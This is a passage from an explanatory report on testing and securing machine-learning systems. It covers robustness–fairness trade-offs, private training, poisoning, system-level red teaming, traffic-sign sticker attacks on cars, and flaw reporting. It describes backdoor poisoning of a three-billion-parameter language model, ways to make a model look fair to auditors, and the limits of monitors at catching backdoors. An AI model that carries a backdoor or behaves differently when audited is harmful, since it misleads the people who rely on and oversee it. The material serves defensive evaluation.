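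| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same, under attack | Selection gap | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 points | 9.2 points |

Adversarial training almost stopped attacks from widening the gap, but barely changed the gap that existed without an attack. Rivas and Frank halved that gap by adding a limit on it during training, which lowered accuracy. The gap narrowed mostly because the share of men selected fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women selected rose by 1.0 point. In their other model, a small neural network, the limit also reversed the equal opportunity gap (the difference in how often the network recognised high-earning men and high-earning women) from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 points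 in women's. These figures varied a lot between runs.

Rivas and Frank note that a 2021 study of the same data by Korn Sooksatra and Rivas found that adversarial training made several fairness measures worse. The effect of adversarial training on groups of people is therefore unsettled.

Differences between image classes are better documented. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) cite earlier work in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes. They used confidence margins to score 17 robust CIFAR-10 models on each class. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have wider gaps between their best and worst classes, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

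The paper's table also supports the opposite conclusion. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is 0.105 to 0.142 for the five models with the highest average scores and 0.177 to 0.327 for the rest. The weakest class scores 0.335 in the top model but only 0.047 in the model with the narrowest gap, which is narrow because all of that model's classes score badly. The comparison also doesn't include versions of the same models without robust training, so it can't show what robust training changed.

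### Why the class near the boundary loses most

Suppose the tumour classifier scores each scan and flags those that reach a threshold. Ten healthy scans look much alike and all score 2. Ten tumour scans vary more, because small tumours look almost healthy, and they score 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 13. A threshold of 3 classifies all 20 correctly.

Now suppose an attacker can raise or lower any score by up to 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the attacker can push every healthy scan up to 5.5 and turn it into a false alarm. Adversarial training looks for the threshold that leaves the most scans correct under attack, and a threshold of 6 does this:

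| Correctly classified | Threshold 3 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no attack | 10 | 10 |
| Tumour, no attack | 10 | 8 |
| Healthy, under attack | 0 | 10 |
| Tumour, under attack | 7 | 4 |

The healthy scans form a tight cluster, so raising the threshold above 5.5 protects all ten from attack. The tumour scans are spread out, and some lie just above the old threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes the classifier miss the smallest tumours even when nobody attacks. Training still raises it because the goal is to minimise total errors, and protecting ten healthy scans prevents more errors than missing three tumours adds. Protecting all ten tumours from attack would take a threshold of 0.5 or lower, which would flag every scan.

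A real network's boundary is far more complicated, but the same reasoning may explain why the results in Shah and colleagues' study are worst for cats and dogs, which resemble each other.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several remedies that set either the margin or the weight of an error separately for each class. In the example, a developer who required a margin of only 1.5 for healthy scans could use a threshold of 4 and catch all ten tumours when there is no attack. An attacker could then cause false alarms with smaller changes than at a threshold of 6.

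*FairSAM* (2025) reports that some training methods make models robust to accidental image corruption, but these models still lose more accuracy for some demographic groups than for others.

### Private training and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, which makes it harder to infer whether that record was in the training data. Developers usually achieve it with DP-SGD. At each training step, the program calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. The privacy budget measures the strength of the guarantee, with lower budgets giving more privacy.

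*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) explains why gradient clipping hurts small groups. A model makes larger errors on kinds of record it has rarely seen, so those records have longer gradients. Suppose 90 records from a common group have gradients of length 1, and 10 from a rare group have gradients of length 5. The rare group contributes 50 of the 140 units of gradient length, or 36%. If the program clips every gradient to length 1, the rare group contributes only 10 of 100 units, so the model learns much less from it.

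In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that training a gender classifier with differential privacy widened the gap between its accuracy on white faces and on Black faces. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) write in *SoK* that such gaps grow as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

Limiting the influence of each record can also weaken poisoning. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, trained a language model with three billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training reviews and measured its attack success rate:

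| Poisoned reviews | Ordinary training | Privacy budget 8 | Privacy budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training stopped the backdoor when 67 reviews were poisoned but had almost no effect when 3,367 were, because it limits the influence of each record, not the combined influence of a large group of similar records. A tester who tried only one of these amounts would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. At a privacy budget of 1, the model's accuracy on normal reviews also fell from about 96% to 88–90%.

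Clipping probably protects against small amounts of poison for the same reason that it harms small groups. It weakens 67 unusual records whether they come from an attacker or from patients with a rare tumour. Similarly, Duddu and colleagues report that removing outliers from the training data, a common defence against poisoning, can remove too many records from minority groups.

### Predicting side effects

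Robust training can also make a model leak more about its training data. Cresswell cites a study by Liwei Song and colleagues in which all six defences against adversarial inputs made membership inference more successful. Adversarial training fits the model to inputs close to each training record, so its behaviour on those records differs more from its behaviour on new ones.

Cresswell found harmful interactions between every pair of five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. He deliberately left out helpful interactions, so his survey is good evidence that conflicts are widespread but not that most interactions are harmful.

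Duddu and colleagues try to explain why a defence against one risk can increase or decrease other risks. They conjecture that most of these side effects come from overfitting, which means doing better on training data than on new data, and from memorising individual records. They list factors related to these two causes, such as how differently a model behaves on training records and new ones, and record how each defence changes each factor and how each risk changes with it. For example, adversarial training increases this difference in behaviour, which membership inference exploits, so they predict that adversarial training will increase the risk of membership inference.

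One prediction that nobody had studied before was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. In tests, this was true when each record had ten attributes, but the effect vanished with 20 or 30. Another previously unstudied prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. With 15 attributes, an attacker could use one type of explanation to tell whether the training data was 50% or 10% women about 81% of the time, but with 35 attributes the attacker did no better than guessing.

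When the method's factors conflict, an expert has to decide which matters most. The links between the factors are correlations rather than proven causes. The method is more useful for choosing which side effects to test than for ruling any out.

Waheed and colleagues developed Amulet, an open-source Python library, to test how a defence against one kind of risk affects another. They surveyed 11 other libraries and found none that could do this. Amulet covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and puts attacks, defences and metrics in a common format.

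Amulet's early results are mixed. Adversarial training changed an attacker's ability to infer people's race or sex only slightly and inconsistently. The paper also suggests that adversarial training may make models easier to copy, but its figures give little support for this. In a separate experiment, copies of undefended models gave the same answers as the originals on 99.1% of census records and 86.5% of CIFAR-10 images. For robust models, the figures were 95.3–98.3% and 78.9–86.8%. Amulet can't yet test several defences together, which a hospital that wanted both robustness and privacy would need.

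### Attacks on fairness scores and explanations

An attacker may want to make a model unfair, or to make an unfair model look fair. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a simulated attack on a model that predicts lung cancer from CT scans. As the researchers corrupted more of the training labels for one sex, the fairness gap between men and women rose almost to its maximum of 1. In a version designed to remove demographic information from the scan data, the gap stayed below 0.05. That does not prove that the predictions stayed good, because if a model can't distinguish men from women, false labels for men may damage its predictions for both.

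Duddu and colleagues cite several studies in which poisoning widened the gap even in models trained to be fair. They also describe poisoning that changes a model's explanations to conceal discrimination.

A vendor who controls a model can hide its discrimination without poisoning any data. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race, but two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, attributed their decisions to harmless features. That year, Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a dishonest organisation could publish a sample of its decisions that looked fair and was hard to distinguish from an honest random sample.

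An organisation may also behave differently while it is being audited. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model to a public chatbot leaderboard that differed from the one it released. An auditor can make this harder by sending test cases through the same channel as ordinary users. The auditor can also record a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, and use it later to check that the organisation is still using the same model.

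A fairness score or an explanation is therefore credible only if nobody has tampered with the data or the model. But protecting them from tampering would not prevent most of the fairness failures described in earlier sections, because those involved no attacker. Amsterdam's welfare model learned from the city's own records, and the employers in the résumé experiment made the biased decisions themselves. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, the selection gap was already 19.0 points before the attack, compared with 23.9 under attack.

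### One score or several

People disagree about what to include in a single number that combines all these properties, though buyers may want one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found significant barriers to standardising the criteria.

The choice of weights is an even bigger problem. Rivas and Frank's three training methods can be compared by a weighted average of balanced accuracy, balanced accuracy under attack, and parity, defined here as 100 minus the selection gap without an attack:

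| Weights: accuracy, accuracy under attack, parity | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | **75.7** | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 72.4 | **74.7** | 72.8 |
| One third each | 73.9 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 75.7 | 77.2 | **79.5** |

The measurements are the same in every row, but each of the three methods ranks first under some choice of weights. With equal weights, adversarial training leads by 0.04 points, far less than the variation between runs. A vendor who chose the weights after seeing the results could make any of the methods look best.

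Shah and colleagues' combined score has the same problem. The score is a model's average robustness minus a multiple of the gap between its best and worst classes. The ranking of two leading models reverses when that multiple passes about 0.09, and they use 0.5 without explaining why.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, proposes expressing the properties in monetary terms. The method estimates how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and what they cost, including fines for privacy and fairness violations, then uses these estimates to simulate many possible years. In an example with illustrative inputs, the average annual loss is $55,884 and the "value at risk" is $81,589.

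Money gives managers a common unit, but this figure is a poor guide to severe harm. Enríquez discards the lowest and highest 10% of simulated losses, then takes the 95th percentile of the rest. This is only about the 86th percentile of all simulated losses, so losses would exceed it in roughly one year in seven. He also uses expected fines as a stand-in for harm to people, so an injury that no regulator punished would count as no loss.

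A safer approach is to set a minimum standard for each property before comparing models. A buyer who required at least 65% balanced accuracy under attack and a selection gap of at most 10 points would accept only the third of Rivas and Frank's methods. Setting these limits still involves a value judgment, but good accuracy can't make up for an unacceptable gap. Cresswell similarly advises developers to rank the properties with the people affected before building a model, then test every property after each change.

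Two public platforms can help with such tests. Dioptra, from NIST, tests different combinations of models, attacks and defences, and records the settings so that others can repeat the experiments. AI Verify, which began as a Singapore government project, combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with checks on how an organisation manages its AI. It does not guarantee that a tested system is free of bias, and it does not set ethical standards, so a hospital using it would still have to choose its own minimum requirements.

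## The algorithm as one component of a system

In a hospital, the tumour classifier is one part of a larger system. A scanner sends images to a server, one program resizes them, the classifier scores them, another program compares each score with a threshold, and a screen shows the flagged scans to a radiologist. An attacker who wants to hide a tumour can interfere at any of these points, but a test of the model alone covers only one of them.

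One reason to treat the algorithm as a component is that a system is not secure unless its algorithm is. Passwords, encryption and firewalls control who may send a file, but not how a model will respond to the picture inside it. An altered scan sent from an approved scanner under a valid login passes all these checks. A car's camera is even more exposed, because it has to capture whatever is beside the road. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that camouflage and deception can still mislead a model behind strong cyber defences.

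A robust algorithm does not make a system secure. Suppose the classifier flags scans that score 0.5 or more, and someone who has broken into the server raises the threshold to 0.95. The model's scores, certified radii and resistance to altered pixels stay the same, but the hospital may now miss most tumours. Police chiefs legitimately changed the results of face searches in the same way when they raised a match threshold and later lowered it. An intruder could also replace the model file or alter scans before they reach the classifier. Even without an intruder, a proof of robustness can fail because the deployed hardware rounds numbers differently.

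A hospital cannot decide where to spend its money from this argument alone. The National Academies consider a break-in the most likely route to an AI component, and write that traditional threats to software and networks "frequently dominate" the newer ones. This is an expert committee's judgment rather than a count of attacks.

### Sandia's assessment method

Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, set out a method for assessing whole systems. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons engineering. Their method extends red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker:

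1. Agree on the goal, the threat model and how the model contributes to the system's purpose.
2. Assemble a team that includes experts in machine learning, in attacks on it and in the system's field of use.
3. Gather information from documents, developers and public sources.
4. Find the points where somebody could affect the model, which are mostly where data enters or leaves.
5. Look for vulnerabilities and assess the model's performance.
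6. Exploit the vulnerabilities, test the model in conditions like those of real use, and record the effects on the rest of the system.
7. Analyse what those effects would do to the system's purpose.
8. Report the findings, including anything the team could not assess.

The technical work covers supporting infrastructure, adversarial machine learning and model performance. The team checks whether an intruder could swap the saved model, edit a threshold or change stored data, and whether the software libraries have known flaws. It tries evasion, poisoning, theft and misuse attacks on the model. To assess performance, it compares the training data with data from the place of use, reports results for important subgroups, and checks that the model does as well inside the system as it does alone.

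The impact analysis combines these findings. Suppose the team can alter scans so that the classifier misses 30% of the tumours it would otherwise flag. Few patients will come to harm if a radiologist reads every scan with equal care, but the attack could be deadly if the hospital lets the classifier clear scans without a second look. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is more serious.

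The method needs a lot of access. Smith and colleagues rate the training data as critical for assessing both performance and attacks, and prefer to start before the system is in use. They rate the operating environment as critical for assessing infrastructure but a low priority for assessing performance. This seems to conflict with their advice to evaluate the model in conditions as close as possible to real use. They describe the method as a starting point and do not report using it to assess any system, so the paper does not show how much the method would find that ordinary testing misses.

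### Attacks on cars that remember signs

The best evidence that component and system scores diverge comes from tests on cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods for making stickers that hide a road sign from a camera (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). Carmakers keep their recognition models secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using two public ones. They drove four recent car models from best-selling US brands past the signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits; one recognises both. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

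This gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign:

| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar research models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the highest published success rate was the only one that failed in every run. The two successful attacks were both against one car's recognition of stop signs, and each worked in all three runs. The component scores therefore overstated the danger to most of the cars and understated it for this one.

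Wang and colleagues found a design feature that may explain part of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

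Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the one car the attacks fooled had it. The carmakers' models may differ too much from the public ones.

The stickers failed in all three runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach a sign 50 metres away, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. This gave the cars many more chances to recognise and remember the sign, so the stickers might work better on a real road.

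### Why a per-frame rate is not enough

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of video frames. A car sees ten frames on its way to the sign, and one clear frame is enough for it to remember. If the frames were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all ten with probability

0.9^10 = 0.35, or 35%

But the frames are not independent. They show the same sticker in almost the same light to the same model, so a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The result depends on how the failures are distributed:

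| Pattern over many approaches | Frames in which the sign is hidden | Approaches on which the car never sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame fails independently | 90% | 35% |
| All ten frames work on 90% of approaches, and none on the rest | 90% | 90% |
| Exactly one frame fails on every approach | 90% | 0% |

A per-frame rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any system rate from 0% to 90%. If frames were independent, a fake sign that fools the model in 10% of them would have a system rate of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, over ten frames. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so a tester has to count whole approaches to measure it.

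Whole approaches are expensive to test, so Wang and colleagues propose estimating the system rate from success rates at different distances. They divide the road into m stretches, each as long as the distance a car covers while memorising a sign. If f₁ to f_m are the attack's success rates in those stretches, then

rate for hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

rate for a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

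Both formulas assume that the stretches are independent. The researchers applied the formula for hiding to stickers tested on the same models used to design them, averaging over several speeds and memorising times:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated system rate | Success at the worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% |

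The last column provides a check that doesn't assume an attack's failures are independent. If a car needs only one clear frame to memorise a sign, a sticker can't hide the sign on a larger share of approaches than it does at the distance where it works least often. This limits RP2 to 10% and FTE to about 3%, so both attacks are weak. The estimate for FTE is above this limit because it includes cars that need up to a second to memorise a sign, which are easier to fool.

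The formulas also reverse the ranking of two kinds of attack. SIB can hide a real sign or create a fake one, and its per-frame success rate was about three times as high for hiding. At the system level, however, the estimated success rate is 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for creating a fake sign. The gap would be smaller if frames tended to fail together, because assuming that they fail independently lowers the estimate for hiding and raises the one for fake signs. Still, a carmaker that looked only at per-frame rates might wrongly prioritize defending against hiding.

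### Road tests without an attacker

Component scores can also mislead when nobody is attacking the system. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied 72 kinds of simulated damage to sensor data, such as rain, blur and noise. They first measured the effect of each on recorded data, then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a self-driving Volkswagen on a 450-metre street. They tested two driving systems, one that steered by camera and one that used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find obstacles and plan a path round them.

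On recorded data, simulated raindrops disturbed the camera system's steering about 3.5 times as much as a frosted-glass blur did, measured by mean squared error. On the street, the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength but oversteered with the blur at three of the five strengths. With LiDAR, the car also drove worse under the disturbance that had the smaller measured effect. Randomly deleting points reduced detections by up to 35%, yet the car finished the route. Adding one kind of noise around detected objects reduced detections by at most about 5%, but the researchers recorded a collision at every strength.

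Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that timing explains some of the LiDAR failures. The system briefly lost and then regained detections of parked cars, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. An average over frames hides these gaps, even though losing the nearest car for half a second may be more dangerous than losing one detection in twenty at random. They made only 119 test drives for dozens of kinds of damage at several strengths, so most individual results come from a single drive, and the overall mismatch is better supported than any one comparison.

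A developer can't assume that the rest of a system will either reduce or worsen the effects of a model's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. It also cites attacks that made a model miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the full driving system.

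Simulators make it cheaper to test a whole system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) feeds altered images to three driving programs in the CARLA simulator and scores the attacks by outcomes such as how much of the route each program completes and how often it leaves its lane. These are the right outcomes to measure, though a simulated camera and road may differ from real ones.

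### The routes that attackers use

Published research may also give a misleading picture of what attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry looked for real attackers who compute gradients to fool a model and found none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this finding and adds that outsiders can't normally see an intrusion detector's gradients or send it queries and read the answers.

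*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that attackers don't need to keep a change too faint for people to notice, so they have easier options. For example, a man allegedly wore wigs to get past ID.me's face checks, attacking the model through a permitted route without any mathematics.

The lack of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems, because the most successful evasion attacks are the least likely to be recorded. A company will often find out eventually that it has lost data, but it may never learn that its detector missed a carefully altered file.

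The main public record is ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods and case studies from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Version 5.0.0 had 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has contributed more than 20 new case studies. ATLAS labels each attack method "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, or "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

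These labels matter because the case studies mix exercises with crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines ATLAS cases that people cite as real-world attacks. It describes some in which academics attacked a real product without malice, and others in which the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. ATLAS can't show how common each route is, because it contains only what people found and chose to share. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that a catalogue of documented attacks will miss new ones.

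Some of the clearest cases involve ordinary break-ins. MITRE (2024) highlights ShadowRay, in which attackers got into servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many computers. Ray had an interface that accepted commands without a password, and some companies had left it open to the internet. The intruders could run their own programs, steal passwords and tamper with models, and adversarial training would not have stopped them. A case from the security company Trend Micro describes how an attacker could compromise a supplier's software and use it to poison a model during development.

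The record therefore gives some support to the National Academies' view that defenders should deal with break-ins first. They should probably deal next with simple tricks that use permitted routes, and then with noise computed to fool the model.

### Protecting the whole system

A threat model for a system covers every stage that data passes through. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, list these stages as data collection, preparation, training, testing, prediction and retraining, and match attacks to them. A simplified version for the tumour classifier might be:

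| Part of the system | What an attacker could do | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Training scans | Add scans with false labels | Record each scan's source and limit who can add any |
| Model file | Replace it | Check the developer's signature |
| Threshold | Raise it so that tumours go unflagged | Sign the settings and log every change |
| New scans | Alter them before or after they reach the server | Authenticate the scanner and train the model for robustness |
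| Classifier's answers | Delete flags | Compare the number of flags sent with the number shown |
| Retraining | Submit false corrections | Have a second person review them |

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a US defence checklist, asks whether developers have tested each component alone and then how the components interact.

Provenance is a record of where a model and its data came from and who changed them. A digital signature protects part of that record. The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key. The hospital uses the developer's public key to check the signature each time it loads the model. A hash alone is not enough, because an intruder could replace it along with the file. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models.

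The signature should also cover the threshold and the program that prepares the scans, or an intruder can change those instead. The file format also matters, because some common formats for saved models can run hidden commands when a user opens the file, while others, such as safetensors, store only data. A signature shows only who approved a file, so if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned scans, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

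Testing won't reliably find such a backdoor. The National Academies call testing every possible trigger intractable. Even a 4-by-4 patch of greyscale pixels has 256^16, or about 10^38, possible patterns. The Academies recommend making it hard for attackers to reach the training data, and adding a monitor that checks the system's performance while it runs. Testers should then plant a backdoor to see whether the monitor detects it. A monitor may catch a backdoor that degrades overall performance, but one missed tumour in a thousand scans would probably look like an ordinary error.

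Limits on permissions reduce the damage from attacks that nobody detects. If the classifier can move scans up the radiologist's list but can't remove any, an attack that hides a tumour from it can delay the reading of that scan but can't prevent it. Such limits matter even more for AI agents, which can take actions by themselves. A hospital's agent might need permission to read appointments, for example, but not to install software or change prescriptions. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks.

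The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives similar advice to government test teams. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter their output. Developers also change these systems so often that a test result may soon be out of date. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, such as the proofs described earlier. It also includes a design for runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one if the system nears a safety limit. The first edition leaves most problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

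### Reporting flaws

Some flaws appear only after release, and the person who finds one may not know whom to tell. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting channels and better protection for outside researchers. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

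The open-source system FLARE-AI produces one report that the user can send to several organisations. The form has six required fields and begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Users can also download a report without sending it.

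A report of a security flaw can go to the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre's staff can review the report, alert the affected companies and issue a CVE identifier. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the standard public numbering system for security flaws. A hospital can use the number to check whether a flaw affects its own software, even if the supplier sells that software under another name.

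Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody had yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The CVE system is also under strain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that the system has about 327,000 records to date and that 50,000 to 70,000 new ones are expected in 2026. In a pilot, the CVE Program lets some frontier AI researchers assign identifiers themselves, except for products whose suppliers already assign them.

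### Repairing a model

Critics of this approach can object that a model cannot be repaired the way software can. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines and then show that the old attack no longer works, but a model's weakness is spread over millions of learned numbers. Retraining the model on one set of altered scans may leave it open to slightly different ones and make it perform worse for some patients. Smith and colleagues write that defences against adversarial attacks have had limited success.

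The objection is right about models but weaker against the systems that use them. A hospital that can't fix a classifier can still restrict who sends it scans, add a second reading or withdraw the classifier. A vehicle that remembers road signs is another example. If an attack hides a sign, a defence that reveals it for a moment may be enough, because the vehicle will remember it. But memory makes fake signs harder to deal with, because the vehicle can also remember a fake sign after detecting it once, so the defence has to work every time.

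Retraining sometimes helps too. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system on damaged images, it performed better in real rain, glare and dirt, and drove as well as before in normal conditions. But this retraining addressed natural conditions, and an attacker would look for weaknesses it had missed.

The word "fixed" therefore needs a different meaning in a report about a model. A developer might state that an attack succeeded in 40% of attempts before retraining and 5% afterwards, and name the new attacks it tried on the retrained model. A CVE record that lists only affected and repaired versions would omit these details.

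### Harm without an attacker

A more serious worry is that a security approach will neglect harm that involves no attacker. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit, and a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside what the model's designers intended. If the tumour classifier misses more tumours in women, that is a flaw, but an attacker may have nothing to exploit. Five of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept only vulnerabilities or security incidents, so a patient who reported this problem to one of them might get no response.

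FLARE-AI accepts reports of both kinds of flaw, so the problem does not arise when a flaw is first reported. It may arise later, because CVE identifiers are meant for security vulnerabilities. A report of unequal error rates could end up in an incident database without an identifier through which other hospitals using the same model could learn of it.

Sandia's method can account for fairness, since assessors are asked to report results separately for important subgroups and to treat significant bias in the data as a risk. But its impact analysis measures harm to the system's purpose. If a welfare office defines that purpose as finding mistaken claims, a needless investigation of an honest applicant counts only as wasted staff time. Amsterdam's office avoided this by making less bias one of its aims from the start. When an assessment team first agrees on the goal, it should therefore name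 the people the system could harm, and count harm to them as a system failure whether or not anyone attacked the system.
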